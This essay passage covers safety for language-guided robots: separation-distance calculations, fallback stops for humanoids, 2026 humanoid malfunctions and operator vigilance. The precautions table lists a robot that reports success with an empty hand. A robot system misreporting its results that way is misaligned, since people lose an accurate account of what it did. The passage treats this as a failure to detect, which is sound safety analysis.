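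Restarting needs as much care as stopping. ER 2 resumes automatically, so if it stops detecting someone who has bent down behind a counter, it could start moving next to them. In the Siemens cell, the robot stays still until an operator has cleared the area and confirmed the restart. Confirming every restart would be tiresome in a home where people walk past all day, and automatic restart is reasonable when a safety-rated sensor covers the whole area.

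### How much distance a robot needs

The protective separation distance is the shortest permissible distance between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot, according to COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications*. It has to cover how far both can move before the robot stops. A simple form of the calculation used with ISO/TS 15066 and ISO 10218 is

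S = v_h · (t_r + t_s) + v_r · t_r + b + m

Here v_h is the person's speed and v_r is the robot's speed toward the person. The reaction time t_r is the time before the robot starts to brake, and the stopping time t_s is the time it then takes to stop. The robot's stopping distance is b, and m is a margin for measurement errors and for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor responds.

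Take a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a robot moving at 1.0 metre per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.3 seconds. With a stopping distance of 0.15 metres and a margin of 0.2 metres,

S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 m

If the robot takes half a second longer to detect her, both keep moving toward each other for that time:

S = 1.6 × 0.9 + 1.0 × 0.6 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 2.39 m

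Every extra second of delay adds 2.6 metres to the required distance. The streaming version of ER 2 receives one image per second, so waiting for the next image could alone raise the distance to 3.69 metres. In Bajrami and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini typically took 4.4 seconds to handle a command with the full history. If a stop took that long to begin, the required distance would be about 12 metres. The fastest model ran on a local computer and typically took 1.26 seconds, which would still require about 4.1 metres.

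Slowing the robot helps mainly because it can then stop sooner. If its speed drops to 0.25 metres per second but its stopping time and distance stay the same, S falls only from 1.09 to about 1.02 metres, because most of S comes from the person's walking. If the slower robot could stop in 0.1 seconds and within one centimetre, S would be about 0.56 metres.

The distance can also change with the robot's speed. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot with an invisible sphere around each part of its arm. A sphere grows when that part speeds up and shrinks when it slows down, and the robot stops if a person enters one. These stops made production take 11% longer, a modest delay for a factory.

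A home robot cannot keep its distance from a person while handing them a pill box. It could instead put the box on a table and back away before the person reaches for it. If it must hand the box over directly, it has to move slowly and rely on its force limit.

### When stopping is dangerous

Ding and colleagues cite an industrial emergency stop that cuts a machine's power with two monitored switches. The whole chain has a calculated rate of about 7 dangerous failures per billion hours, which meets performance level e. A walking humanoid cannot use this method because it would fall over without power.

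In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather ranks stability as the leading safety concern for humanoids. Stopping mid-step or braking too hard can tip a humanoid over. Its safe fallback is to finish its current step, put both feet down and stand still with its power on, while everyone stays farther away than it could fall.

Ding and colleagues built this fallback for a Unitree G1 carrying small cubes beside a conveyor. A light curtain and an emergency button sent a stop signal through a safety-rated computer and a wireless link. A watchdog timer also made the robot stand still if no message arrived in time. The researchers broke the link in four ways, three times each, and the robot was standing still within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials.

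The 12 successes are encouraging, but they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. The robot also relies on its ordinary balancing software to stay upright during the stop. That software runs on a computer without a safety rating, so the stop as a whole has no safety level.

The humanoid is also slow to stop. Ding and colleagues estimate a worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds, but the component delays add up to closer to 1.3 seconds if the wireless link takes as long as its watchdog timer allows. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds, more than the 1.5-metre width of the researchers' cell. Any movement of the robot toward the person would add to that distance.

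A robot lifting a patient must not drop her or leave her hanging if the power fails. Its brakes have to hold her without power. A simple controller that has its own battery and doesn't use the VLA can then lower her slowly onto a surface chosen before the lift began. The robot shouldn't start the lift unless that surface will stay clear. A carer also needs a way to lower the patient by hand, as many electric patient hoists already allow.

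A surgical robot that freezes can harm the patient because breathing moves the tissue against the tool. Pulling the tool out automatically could tear whatever it holds, and opening a clamp could restart bleeding. A safer fallback is to stop cutting, switch off any heat at the tip, keep clamps closed and let the arm yield to small movements until a surgeon takes over. The surgeon needs a mechanical way to release the instrument in case the software doesn't restart.

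A fallback must work without the part that has failed. If a robot holding a patient stops because its camera is covered, it needs a way to lower the patient without using the camera.

### Humanoid accidents in 2026

Several humanoids malfunctioned in public in 2026, but the reports do not show that any of them misunderstood an instruction or misread a scene.

In the best-known case, a humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August fell on its back and thrashed its arms and legs after its remote connection reportedly failed, according to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference*. Engineers struggled to switch it off. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* gives the same cause, which is plausible but unconfirmed because both articles rely on a circulating video and neither cites an investigation.

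A columnist for the Indian newspaper Mint responded by calling for a hardware switch that cuts power for movement and works without Wi-Fi or the cloud. Such a switch would have been right once the robot was on the floor, but it could have caused the fall if someone had used it while the robot was walking. A humanoid therefore needs a controlled stop for when it is upright and a power cut for when it is lying down or supported. Staff also need a clear rule for when to use each.

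Two other accidents happened while robots were performing stunts or imitating people. In September, a robot meant to mimic human movements kicked a remote control out of an engineer's hand, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026). In October, Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed flip in a kung fu demonstration, as Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports.

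Accidents like these can also happen to a robot that has no language model. Keeping people out of the robot's reach would protect bystanders, but better speech recognition would not prevent these accidents. They are also weak evidence about how often language-guided robots fail, because videos of a flailing robot spread much faster than videos of a robot bringing the wrong box.

### Supervisors and remote operators

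A person can take over when a robot is stuck. 1X's NEO home robot works by itself 60% to 70% of the time, according to a product-liability lawyer writing on Mondaq, and an operator in California with a virtual-reality headset handles the rest. The operator can see into the owner's home, which reduces the owner's privacy.

At those rates, one operator could cover only about three robots on average, even with perfect scheduling. If each robot needed help only 2% of the time, one operator could watch ten. Two or more would still need help at once about 1.6% of the time, so every robot needs a safe way to wait.

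An operator reacts too slowly to replace a protective stop. If she takes a second to notice a person and press a button, the protective distance in the earlier example grows by more than two metres, even without network delay. If the connection drops, she can't stop the robot at all, so its watchdog and fallback have to run on the robot.

Operators also find it hard to stay attentive when little goes wrong, such as when they watch a robot fold towels all afternoon. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied much the same task in 1948. He had people watch a moving pointer for two hours to spot rare double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour.

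People check a machine less when it is usually right. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and co-authors had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when its reliability varied. They did much better with the constant system when watching it was their only task, but a nurse on a busy ward usually has other tasks to do at the same time.

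In the earlier example of a ward robot, a nurse caught 95% of wrong doses. If her attention slipped and she caught only a third, about 13 times as many would reach patients. The robot would have to make about one-thirteenth as many errors to offset this.

People may trust a robot even after seeing it fail. In 2016, Paul Robinette and co-authors at Georgia Tech filled a building with artificial smoke and had a robot guide people during a staged fire alarm. All 26 participants followed it, although it had just guided half of them badly to a room. The experiment was small, and some participants may have suspected that the emergency wasn't real.

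*CALM* (2026) finds that the point at which people stop an approaching humanoid depends on how it holds its arms as well as on its distance. Because people's judgment varies, a stop button within reach is a useful addition to a protective distance but cannot replace it.

Supervision works better when the task cannot continue without the person's check. A nurse who has to scan a box before its lid unlocks will notice a mismatch more reliably than one who only watches the robot and speaks up if something looks wrong.

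### Which precautions fit which failures

The table lists a visible sign for each failure, but someone has to be watching to see it.

| Failure | Visible sign | Precaution | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misheard command | The robot reads back a different request | Require a button press before any dangerous action | The user approves without listening, or cannot follow the read-back |
| Moved camera | The hand repeatedly misses on the same side | Before each task, check the view against a mark on the robot's base | Someone knocks the camera during the task |
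| Ignored word | The robot does its usual task whatever the user asks | Test requests with changed meanings, and block actions that the site does not need | The robot does a permitted action with the wrong object |
| Unfamiliar position | The hand closes on air or hits something nearby | Keep objects in marked places, and limit speed and force | Someone leaves the object elsewhere, or the robot spills a hot drink |
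| Undetected error | The robot reports success with an empty hand | Confirm delivery with a scale or barcode scanner | The sensor fails too, or staff stop responding to it |

These precautions make some uses reasonable now. A robot can sort parts in a factory cell if a safety-rated sensor stops it before anyone comes within reach. If the robot is a humanoid, the cell also has to keep people away from where it could fall, without relying on the robot's uncertified stop. A slow, wheeled robot with a safety-rated scanner can carry laundry along a care-home corridor, since it can stop without falling and a dropped towel won't hurt anyone. At home, a light, weak arm can fetch slippers for an adult who can see what it brings and reach the stop button.

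It is reasonable for a robot to carry medicine only if the box stays locked until a nurse has checked it and the planner's terms of use allow such work. Google DeepMind's terms for ER 2 do not allow it. The nurse's check is needed because speed limits and protective distances do not protect against a wrong dose.

Current precautions are not enough to let a humanoid walk freely among small children or frail residents, because its stop function has no safety rating and it could injure someone by falling. It is also too early to let robots lift patients on a spoken command. The robot has to touch the patient, so it cannot keep a protective distance, and a low force limit would prevent the lift. In surgery, language-guided robots remain suitable only for research with a surgeon ready to take over, because a robot that stops half a second late may already have cut a blood vessel.
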